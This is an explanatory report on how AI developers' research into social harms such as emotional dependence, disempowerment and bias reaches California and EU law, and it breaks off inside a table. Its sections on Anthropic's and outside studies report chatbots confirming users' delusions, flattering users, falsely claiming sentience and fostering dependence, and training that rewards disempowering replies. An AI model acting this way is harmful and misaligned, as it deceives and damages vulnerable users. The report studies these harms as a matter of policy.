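# How AI developers' research on harm feeds into binding accountability and regulation

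## What is AI harm research, and what makes a rule binding?

*Developers* are companies that train artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as distinct from the much larger number of businesses that only use models trained by others. Developers test a model before releasing it, watch how people use it afterwards, and write up what went wrong. This is *harm research*, meaning any systematic study of the damage an AI system does or could do, whether the developer publishes it, reports it to a government or keeps it to itself. Some of the damage comes from a technical failure, as when a model breaks into a computer network without permission. Much of it is *social harm*, meaning damage to people's health, judgment, relationships, work or rights.

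Governments want this research because they could not easily do it themselves. Developers hold the conversation records, the unreleased models and much of the expertise. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Developers' findings could ease this dilemma because they are often the earliest evidence. But a finding by itself creates no new obligation. A developer that knows, and even publishes, that its chatbot harms some users may still be free to leave the chatbot unchanged.

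### Four kinds of harm research

Some research on harm studies how people actually use AI systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using a method meant to protect users' privacy. They looked for exchanges that risked distorting a user's picture of reality, or leading the user to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. They call this "situational disempowerment potential". The word "potential" matters because a conversation log does not show what the user did next. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI made a similar kind of estimate, finding signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or roughly a million of its 700 million weekly users.

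Before release, a developer's staff or outside specialists test the model by putting it through standard sets of problems or by deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). Developers commonly publish the results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies the model and describes its training, test results and known risks. What they test for depends a good deal on the developer's *safety framework*, a published document setting out which risks the developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. According to Bengio and colleagues, most frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously, and only a minority cover such matters as unlawful discrimination at scale. Emotional dependence is also hard to catch at this stage because it develops over weeks of use, and nobody has used the model for that long before release.

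An incident account describes what the system did in a single event, who was harmed, and what the developer changed afterwards. It can establish that a harm is possible but not how common it is, since a developer that publishes ten accounts may have had ten incidents or a thousand.

Staff may use any of these methods in internal studies, but they write those studies for colleagues. A product team might compare two versions of a chatbot and send management a memo on which one kept users talking longer and how it harmed them. California's legislature referred to such work in the findings that open its 2025 AI safety statute, writing that companies "conduct internal research on their technologies' impacts" and that public trust would benefit from access to information (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). Outsiders may not know that a given internal study exists, let alone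 whether it is any good.

### Published, reported or internal

*Disclosure* means making a finding known to the public or to a government, by choice or because the law requires it. Who can act on a finding depends on how widely the developer has disclosed it.

Anyone can act on a published finding. Academics can try to repeat the study, legislators can cite it in support of a bill, and lawyers can attach it to a complaint. But the developer chooses what to publish unless a law prescribes the contents.

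A finding that a developer reports only to a government is available to the officials who receive it and anyone they may lawfully share it with. Under the California statute, developers report the most serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office or the Attorney General may forward the reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The statute exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a journalist, or an injured user with a claim against the developer, cannot get one by asking. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

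If the developer keeps a finding internal, only its management can act on it at first. Outsiders may learn of it if a regulator has the legal power to demand documents, or if an employee discloses them. They may also learn of it through *discovery*, the stage of a US lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Discovery happens only after somebody has sued, usually without having seen the documents that would best support the claim.

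### Duty, enforcer, sanction

A *binding rule* is a duty that a government or court can enforce with a penalty or an order. The duty must be definite enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has met it, someone must have the legal right to enforce it, and there must be a sanction, such as a fine, a payment to the injured person, or an order to stop. *Enforcement* is the use of that legal right in an actual case. *Accountability* is broader. A developer is accountable when it must answer for its conduct to somebody who can impose consequences. A damaging newspaper story produces a kind of accountability without a binding rule. Accountability is binding when it is backed by a binding rule.

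Suppose a developer adopts a policy that its chatbot will suggest a break after two hours of continuous conversation. The duty is clear enough, but the developer can delete the policy at any time, and outsiders usually have no right to demand that the developer follow it.

A voluntary pledge is a promise to somebody else, often a government, and companies often make one together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers pledged to publish safety frameworks. Breaking such a pledge damages a company's reputation more than dropping an internal policy does, but the legal position is much the same. In an interview, CIVICUS Lens' *AI Governance* (2026), Harvard research fellow Caio Machado points out that the company can change its commitment later, that no independent body can review its decisions or penalise it, and that the pledge does not apply to competitors. Pledges are still the preferred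 instrument in Washington. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met the President in September 2026 and endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation.

A statute applies to every company within its definitions, whether or not the company agreed to it. The legislature also decides who may enforce it, which matters as much as how the duty is worded. The law firm WilmerHale found that all but one of the AI and privacy bills California enacted in 2026 left enforcement to state agencies or the Attorney General. A person harmed by a breach of those laws depends on an official to enforce them.

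A court judgment is binding in the strictest sense, since the losing party must pay or do what the court orders. It directly binds only the parties to the case, although an appeal court's reasoning can govern later cases, and other developers may change their products to avoid a similar suit.

Two statutes matter most for developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the Attorney General may sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation.

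The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They may rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Since August 2026, developers that breach their duties can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026).

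Both laws complicate the distinction between a policy and a rule. A safety framework is a company policy, but SB 53 makes it enforceable while leaving most of its content to the company. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Developers design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check the claims. On that view, SB 53 was never meant to settle what developers must do about each harm, so it remains unclear how a particular harm gets its own rule.

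### One finding, four routes

In an invented example, a developer's researchers follow 40,000 users of a chatbot for six months. They find that a new version, which remembers past conversations and has a warmer manner, deepens dependence in about one user in 200. These users see their friends less and become distressed when the service is down. Such an effect is plausible but far from certain in real life. Bengio and colleagues describe some studies that link heavy use of companion chatbots to loneliness and dependence, and others that find no measurable effect. The developer's managers read the study. What would have to happen before they had a duty to change the chatbot?

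**The legislature.** Legislators can act on a finding only if the developer publishes it or somebody brings it to them. They must then write a duty into a bill, choose an enforcer and a sanction, and win enough votes to pass it. In California, the Governor then has a fixed period to sign or veto the bill, which becomes law unsigned if the Governor does neither. Research usually reaches legislators through the analyses that committee staff write for them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, considering a 2026 bill on children and chatbots, noted that many studies "point to the addictive nature of these chatbots".

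A related bill did become law. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), companies that operate companion chatbots must, from July 2027, assess the risks to minors before releasing a new chatbot, and must submit to independent child safety audits. Public prosecutors can sue them, and so can a child who suffers actual harm. The law therefore has a duty, an enforcer and a sanction, but it protects only minors, so it would not cover the dependent users in the invented study if they are adults.

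Two sets of official recommendations from 2026 can look much like law, but neither binds a developer until a legislature enacts it. In September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the California government's recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and have authority to order an emergency shutdown.

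A regulator can use only the powers that a statute grants it, so the first question is whether the statute covers this sort of harm. The two main laws differ on this. The definition of systemic risk in the EU AI Act's *Article 55* includes negative effects on public health and on "the society as a whole". Widespread dependence could fall within it if the AI Office accepts that the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities and significant across the EU market. The developer's general duty to mitigate systemic risk would then require it to address dependence.

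SB 53 has no such opening. Its central concept is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident of a few listed types, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage to property. The single-incident requirement excludes harm that builds slowly across many people, such as a million users each growing more dependent on a chatbot.

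A user who has been harmed can sue in court without waiting for a new statute, because the general law of negligence and defective products already imposes duties of care. The user must show, roughly, that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The invented study would help greatly with the first point, since it proves that the developer knew of the danger. It would help much less with causation. A rate of one in 200 does not identify which users the chatbot harmed, and the developer's lawyers would argue that this user was already isolated, citing studies that suggest existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. If the developer never published the study, the user would have to obtain it in discovery. The developer would have to change the chatbot only if the court ordered it to. Many cases settle instead, and the developer pays without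 a court ruling on what it should have done.

An **auditor** examines a system or a company and reports on it, but cannot order changes. California has created a category of *independent verification organization*, an outside body that the state designates as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the criteria, and does not require any developer to hire such a body. If a user later sues over harm, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An auditor who discovered the dependence problem could therefore record it and recommend a remedy, but the developer could decline. The recommendation would have force only if a legislature made passing the audit a condition of release, a regulator opened an investigation, or a court treated the ignored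 warning as evidence of carelessness.

Auditors still matter, because the other routes depend on someone being able to establish the facts. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objected that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's sponsors removed this requirement, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns.

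## What do developers publish about social harm, and what do they leave out?

Legislators, regulators and lawyers who want to act on a social harm usually have to start with what developers have chosen to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several large studies of their chatbots' users. Most of these studies count conversations that contain a warning sign, which is a poor guide to how many people a chatbot has harmed. The system cards and other reports that developers issue with new models contain little about social harm, and on some subjects less than they did a few years ago.

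### Influence on beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues' January 2026 study of Claude examines how a chatbot can disempower someone by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. The researchers' example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

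The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they compare to a visit to the doctor. The doctor's control over prescriptions and influence on what patients understand about their own health create that potential, but actual disempowerment depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A lightweight Claude model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion. For example, a conversation was severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, and severe for actions if the user handed over many decisions in several parts of life. Software then grouped similar cases and summarised each group, so researchers could study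 the patterns without reading individual users' chats.

A Claude model was therefore grading Claude's conversations. The researchers compared its grades with human ones and found more than 95% within one level on a four-level scale. That is a loose standard, since a grader that called every severe case moderate would still meet it. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

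About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations depends heavily on what people use the product for, so a chatbot used mostly by programmers could have a low average rate and still handle personal advice badly.

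In the worst cases, Claude responded to elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built on each confirmation. In other cases, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives. Users mostly asked for this. Anthropic describes people as voluntarily handing over their judgment, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had turned into actual disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it, and some may not notice its influence. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic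 Study Finds*, reported on a different experiment in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice and only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

To see how users felt about these exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe. Ratings fell below average where the transcript showed that a user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

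Developers commonly train chatbots with a *preference model*, a second model that predicts which answers people will like and rewards the chatbot for producing them. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies to test a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the disempowering reply. A developer that trains on short-term approval may therefore be making disempowerment worse while its satisfaction figures improve.

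In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Users may have changed, become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or started rating different kinds of conversations as ordinary failures became rarer. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards worked mainly on single exchanges and might miss patterns that develop over many exchanges. This may be the most useful sentence in the publication for an outsider, because it identifies something the developer could fix.

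### How many people is 0.15%?

OpenAI has published rates for users instead of conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the 0.15% estimate for emotional attachment and also estimates how many weekly users showed signs of a mental health emergency. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when the estimates appeared in October 2025, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

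| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

At a weekly rate of 0.15%, 1.2 million of 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning each week. The rows cannot be added together, because some users show more than one sign. A yearly total also cannot be calculated from the weekly rate alone. It would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The true number lies somewhere between, and OpenAI would need to follow users over time to find it.

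When the thing being detected is this rare, even a low error rate can distort estimates of how common it is. Suppose that 1,000 people in a group of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. The detection system finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000, which is fewer than one in a thousand. It has flagged 1,500 people, or 0.15% of the group, and nearly half of them are false alarms. Taking 0.15% as the true rate would overestimate the problem by half. A system that missed more cases and raised fewer false alarms could underestimate it. OpenAI explains the difficulty in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, but gives no error rates for its own system. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

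Anthropic's rates are per conversation, so they need a different conversion. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Those might involve 76,000 people, or far fewer who each have several. If every conversation carried the same risk, which is unlikely, someone who had 300 conversations in a year would have about a one in five chance of at least one severe case.

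OpenAI's earlier research suggests that emotional content is heavily concentrated among a small share of users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for such content, including users seeking support and the chatbot using pet names. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Most of them rarely or never triggered a given classifier, but some in the top tenth triggered it in more than half of their conversations, so an average over all users describes neither group well.

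The October figures also leave out how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut responses falling short of its own standards by 65% to 80% in recent use, depending on the type of problem, but did not publish the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference when more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. The new model met the standards in 91% of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a reliable estimate of how many people received bad responses.

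OpenAI wrote the standards with advice from clinicians. When clinicians rated individual responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator who wanted to turn "responds appropriately to a suicidal user" into a testable duty would face the same disagreement.

OpenAI committed to including emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard tests for later models. But OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new figure of more than 900 million weekly users and no new rates for any of the signs. At the old rate of 0.15%, 900 million users would include 1.35 million people showing such signs. That calculation assumes that neither the users nor the chatbot had changed in four months, though OpenAI was trying to change the chatbot during that time.

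### Does the chatbot cause the harm?

Many people are in distress whether or not they use a chatbot. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a week, ChatGPT may have made some of them worse off and others better off, and many would be in the same state without it. Researchers need a comparison to distinguish these cases.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes an experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Before and after the four weeks, they measured participants' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence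 on the chatbot and compulsive use.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so neither change can be confidently attributed to it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended on it more. This does not show that limiting usage would help, because the researchers did not control how long people used ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum, and lonely people may use it more. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations with it.

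The random assignment does allow a fairer comparison between versions of the product. For the same amount of use, people assigned either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text, although these advantages faded with heavier use. But the engaging voice kept people talking for 6.16 minutes a day, against 4.35 for text. If longer use does harm, comparing people with equal use leaves out part of the harm the engaging voice causes. The trial was also a mild test of dependence, because average use was about five minutes a day and nobody averaged more than 28. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial.

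A later academic experiment came closer to the missing comparison. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people had gone back to AI. The effect was modest and the statistical evidence for it not overwhelming (p = 0.03 at the end of the abstention), but the experiment is better evidence of causation than a correlation with usage time.

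Of these people, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use of ChatGPT. When they could not ask ChatGPT for help, some asked other people. A classifier that searches conversations for affection or distress would not flag a request to fix a spreadsheet, even if that request replaced a chat with a colleague. OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods could therefore miss this kind of harm altogether.

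Anthropic published a further study, *Wellbeing and AI use*, on December 2, 2026. Among the roughly 2,000 Claude users it covers, wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. If the link is causal, a cap on hours would miss the main problem. But it could equally be that wellbeing affects how people approach AI.

### Severity and life outside the chat

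The 0.15% might include both a user who mentions a romantic attachment to a chatbot and one who has stopped seeing friends because of it. Outside researchers have tried to describe the serious cases by going to the people affected. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from conversations provided by 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and did so much more often in long conversations, which suggests that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on.

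*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which involve delusions. Nobody can derive a rate from either study, because people who report a harm are not a random sample of users. But both studies give a sense of what a severe case involves, which the developers' percentages do not.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines 114 conversations with companion chatbots from Character.AI and Replika. Behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance were fairly widespread, but actual harm to the user in the relationship was substantially less common and did not follow from any one behaviour. It depended more on combinations, such as distress together with a lack of other support. Academic researchers who work from transcripts face the same limits as developers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tracks eight chatbot behaviours,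 including asking users to stay for the chatbot's own sake and promising to agree with them whatever the evidence. The researchers chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, but did not try to show that harm had followed.

Some gaps in the published figures would be easier to fill. OpenAI's October estimates do not separate minors from adults, though much of the legislation on chatbots does. A survey in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told no one, so parents and doctors have little chance to notice bad advice, and the developer may hold the only record of it.

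### What is missing from reports on new models

Developers publish studies of users only occasionally. They report more regularly on new models, so it is easier to check what those reports omit. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 such reports and 248 sources published after a model's release, mostly by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

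Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 if it reported nothing, 1 if it mentioned the subject vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results, and 3 if it also described the method in enough detail for a reader to understand those results. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, so a paper that did not cover bias would not have entered the bias category. But developers' reports scored 0 on every subject they did not cover. The developers' low average is therefore the more informative number. It means that their reports contained, on average, less than a vague mention of each subject.

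Developers differed a good deal, as these average scores for reports issued with their models show:

| Developer | Bias | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

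Anthropic's low position doesn't take its disempowerment study into account, because Reuel and colleagues collected their sources before that study appeared. They also deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, including effects on trust, inequality and jobs, and emotional dependence was not among their seven subjects. A developer can do well on one kind of social harm and disclose almost nothing about another, and a single transparency score will hide this. The scores also measure how much detail a developer gave, not the quality of its tests.

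The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 indicators, but Reuel and colleagues note that it covers risk evaluations only in aggregate. For instance, it checks whether a developer evaluated unintentional harm, without separating privacy from bias.

### Why developers report less than they did

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. New models' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. For bias, the average fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the following quarter. Some of these averages cover very few models (only four in the 2022 quarter), and the mix of developers changed over time, so comparing each developer with its own past gives firmer evidence. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models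 up to Llama 2, but only mentioned them vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting by Google and Anthropic changed in a similar way.

The researchers interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One interviewee from a company said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies reported nothing because they did not want to look bad. Developers reported more on sensitive content. An interviewee said this was because businesses worry about being embarrassed by a toxic answer, so their risk management already covers toxicity.

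Ten interviews are too few to show how the whole industry thinks, and some of the omissions have a more innocent explanation. Interviewees complained that many subjects had no good tests and that designing them took a long time. That is a reasonable defence for omitting privacy or the treatment of data workers, where methods are weak, but a poor one for omitting environmental impact, which several developers had reported a few years earlier.

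Outsiders can make up for some of this by testing released models for bias, which they can do without the developer's help and often do more thoroughly. But they cannot work out how much electricity was used to train a model, or how much the people who labelled its data were paid, unless somebody discloses the records. Only 8% of developers' reports contained anything about data and moderation labour, and there was almost no outside work on it either.

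One company interviewee told the researchers that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If this is typical, a legislature that waits for developers' findings before regulating may be waiting for research that developers won't do until they are regulated. Reuel and colleagues favour mandatory transparency, but they also suggest legal protection for developers that report in good faith, so that developers are less afraid of a candid finding being used against them. These proposals conflict, because a protection strong enough to encourage candour could also stop an injured user from relying on the finding in court.

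## Has research on chatbots and jobs led to new laws?

Since 2025, American states have passed a series of laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Developers and academics were publishing studies of emotional dependence at the same time. Several teenagers also died after long exchanges with chatbots, their parents sued, and newspapers printed extracts from the transcripts. These cases could also have prompted the laws, so crediting research with a law requires separating its effect from theirs.

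### How to tell whether a finding influenced a law

Four questions help determine whether a finding led to a law. Did the finding come before the bill? Does the bill or any of the legislature's analyses cite it? Does a provision match it? Would lawsuits and journalism alone have been enough to produce the bill?

Timing can show only that a study came too late to influence a law. A citation is better evidence, but California committee staff write their analyses after a legislator has introduced the bill, so a study they cite may only support a decision already made. A provision that matches the research is stronger evidence when it is specific. Anyone who had read about a suicide might think of requiring chatbots to refer people to a crisis line, but they would be less likely to think of banning rewards at unpredictable intervals without some knowledge of how habits form.

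The fourth question can only be answered indirectly, because nobody can rerun a legislative session without the research. One approach is to check whether legislators also addressed harms that researchers had documented but that had no well-known victims. It also matters whether a finding put a subject on the agenda, shaped a particular duty, or gave a bill's supporters an answer to an objection. The last of these is important because objections often determine how much of a bill survives.

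### SB 243: California's first chatbot law

OpenAI described the risk of emotional reliance before California legislators took it up. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o reported that some early testers seemed to be forming a connection with the model, using phrases such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these cases apparently benign but said the effects needed study over longer periods. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of SB 243 for an April hearing, quoted the passage at length.

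The finding came first, and the legislature's staff cited it. But the staff also wrote that the concern was "not just hypothetical" and cited the cases of two teenage users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. One had begun to cut himself, and the other, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida, had killed himself. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, said in his statement to the committee that Setzer's death had made the danger to children evident, and he did not mention OpenAI's research. The news site StateScoop also reported that Setzer's death partly inspired the bill.

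To limit dependence, the early text would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required regular outside audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, contains neither requirement. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, says that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the bill's authors made substantial changes at the industry's request.

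The surviving provisions deal mainly with suicide and deception. The law applies to *operators*, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, whether or not they trained the underlying model. An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop, legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation.

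These duties match the deaths much more closely than they match the research. They do very little for a user who never mentions suicide but stops seeing friends, the sort of effect OpenAI had raised in its system card.

Research probably had more influence on which chatbots the law covers. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet argued that the definition of a companion chatbot was too broad because it included general-purpose systems like ChatGPT. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *Companion chatbots* (2025) that these systems can also foster harmful relationships. They pointed to *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, citing a 2023 paper by Anthropic researchers. They also noted that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update four days after release because the chatbot had become too flattering. The final definition exempts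 chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, but has no general exemption for ChatGPT and its competitors.

Another objection, from TechNet's coalition, was that yearly reports would add significant costs without much benefit. The staff answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts, so it was "reasonable to assume" that they counted how often those systems were triggered. This was a guess, though a plausible one. A company that has shown it can detect a harm will find it harder to argue that reporting the harm is impractical.

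From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data. The early bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The second figure would have been especially useful, because it concerns the product's behaviour. The number of referrals is ambiguous because it could rise if more users are in danger, if detection improves, or if a cautious company tells its chatbot to give out the crisis number at the slightest hint of risk.

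OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis after Newsom signed SB 243, later in the same month, so they cannot have influenced the law.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with them. Newsom objected that this might amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. The wording would also have given developers a reason not to test their chatbots for harm, because a test that found even rare failures could serve as proof that the failures were foreseeable.

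### SB 1119: the 2026 law on children and chatbots

OpenAI played a larger part in the next law, though more through drafting and lobbying than through research. In 2025 the company lobbied against child safety legislation, according to *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office. Early in 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, in proposing a ballot measure on children and chatbots. Other child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to how its backers had pursued it, and the two organisations halted the effort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill as attempts to build on the measure's framework.

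Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to Governor Newsom about the bill shortly before it passed. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. The Senate gave it final approval three days later, 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on September 10. The law, called Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide.

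The letter's only finding is that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. It contains no finding about harm, and the Governor can't learn much about risk from this figure, because a teenager who asks for help with algebra may also ask for help with despair in the same week and would still count among the nine in ten.

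The main duties, from the enacted text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, differ in who can enforce them:

| Duty | What the operator must do | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, assess the risks to children, document the methods and results, and reasonably mitigate the risks found | Public prosecutors |
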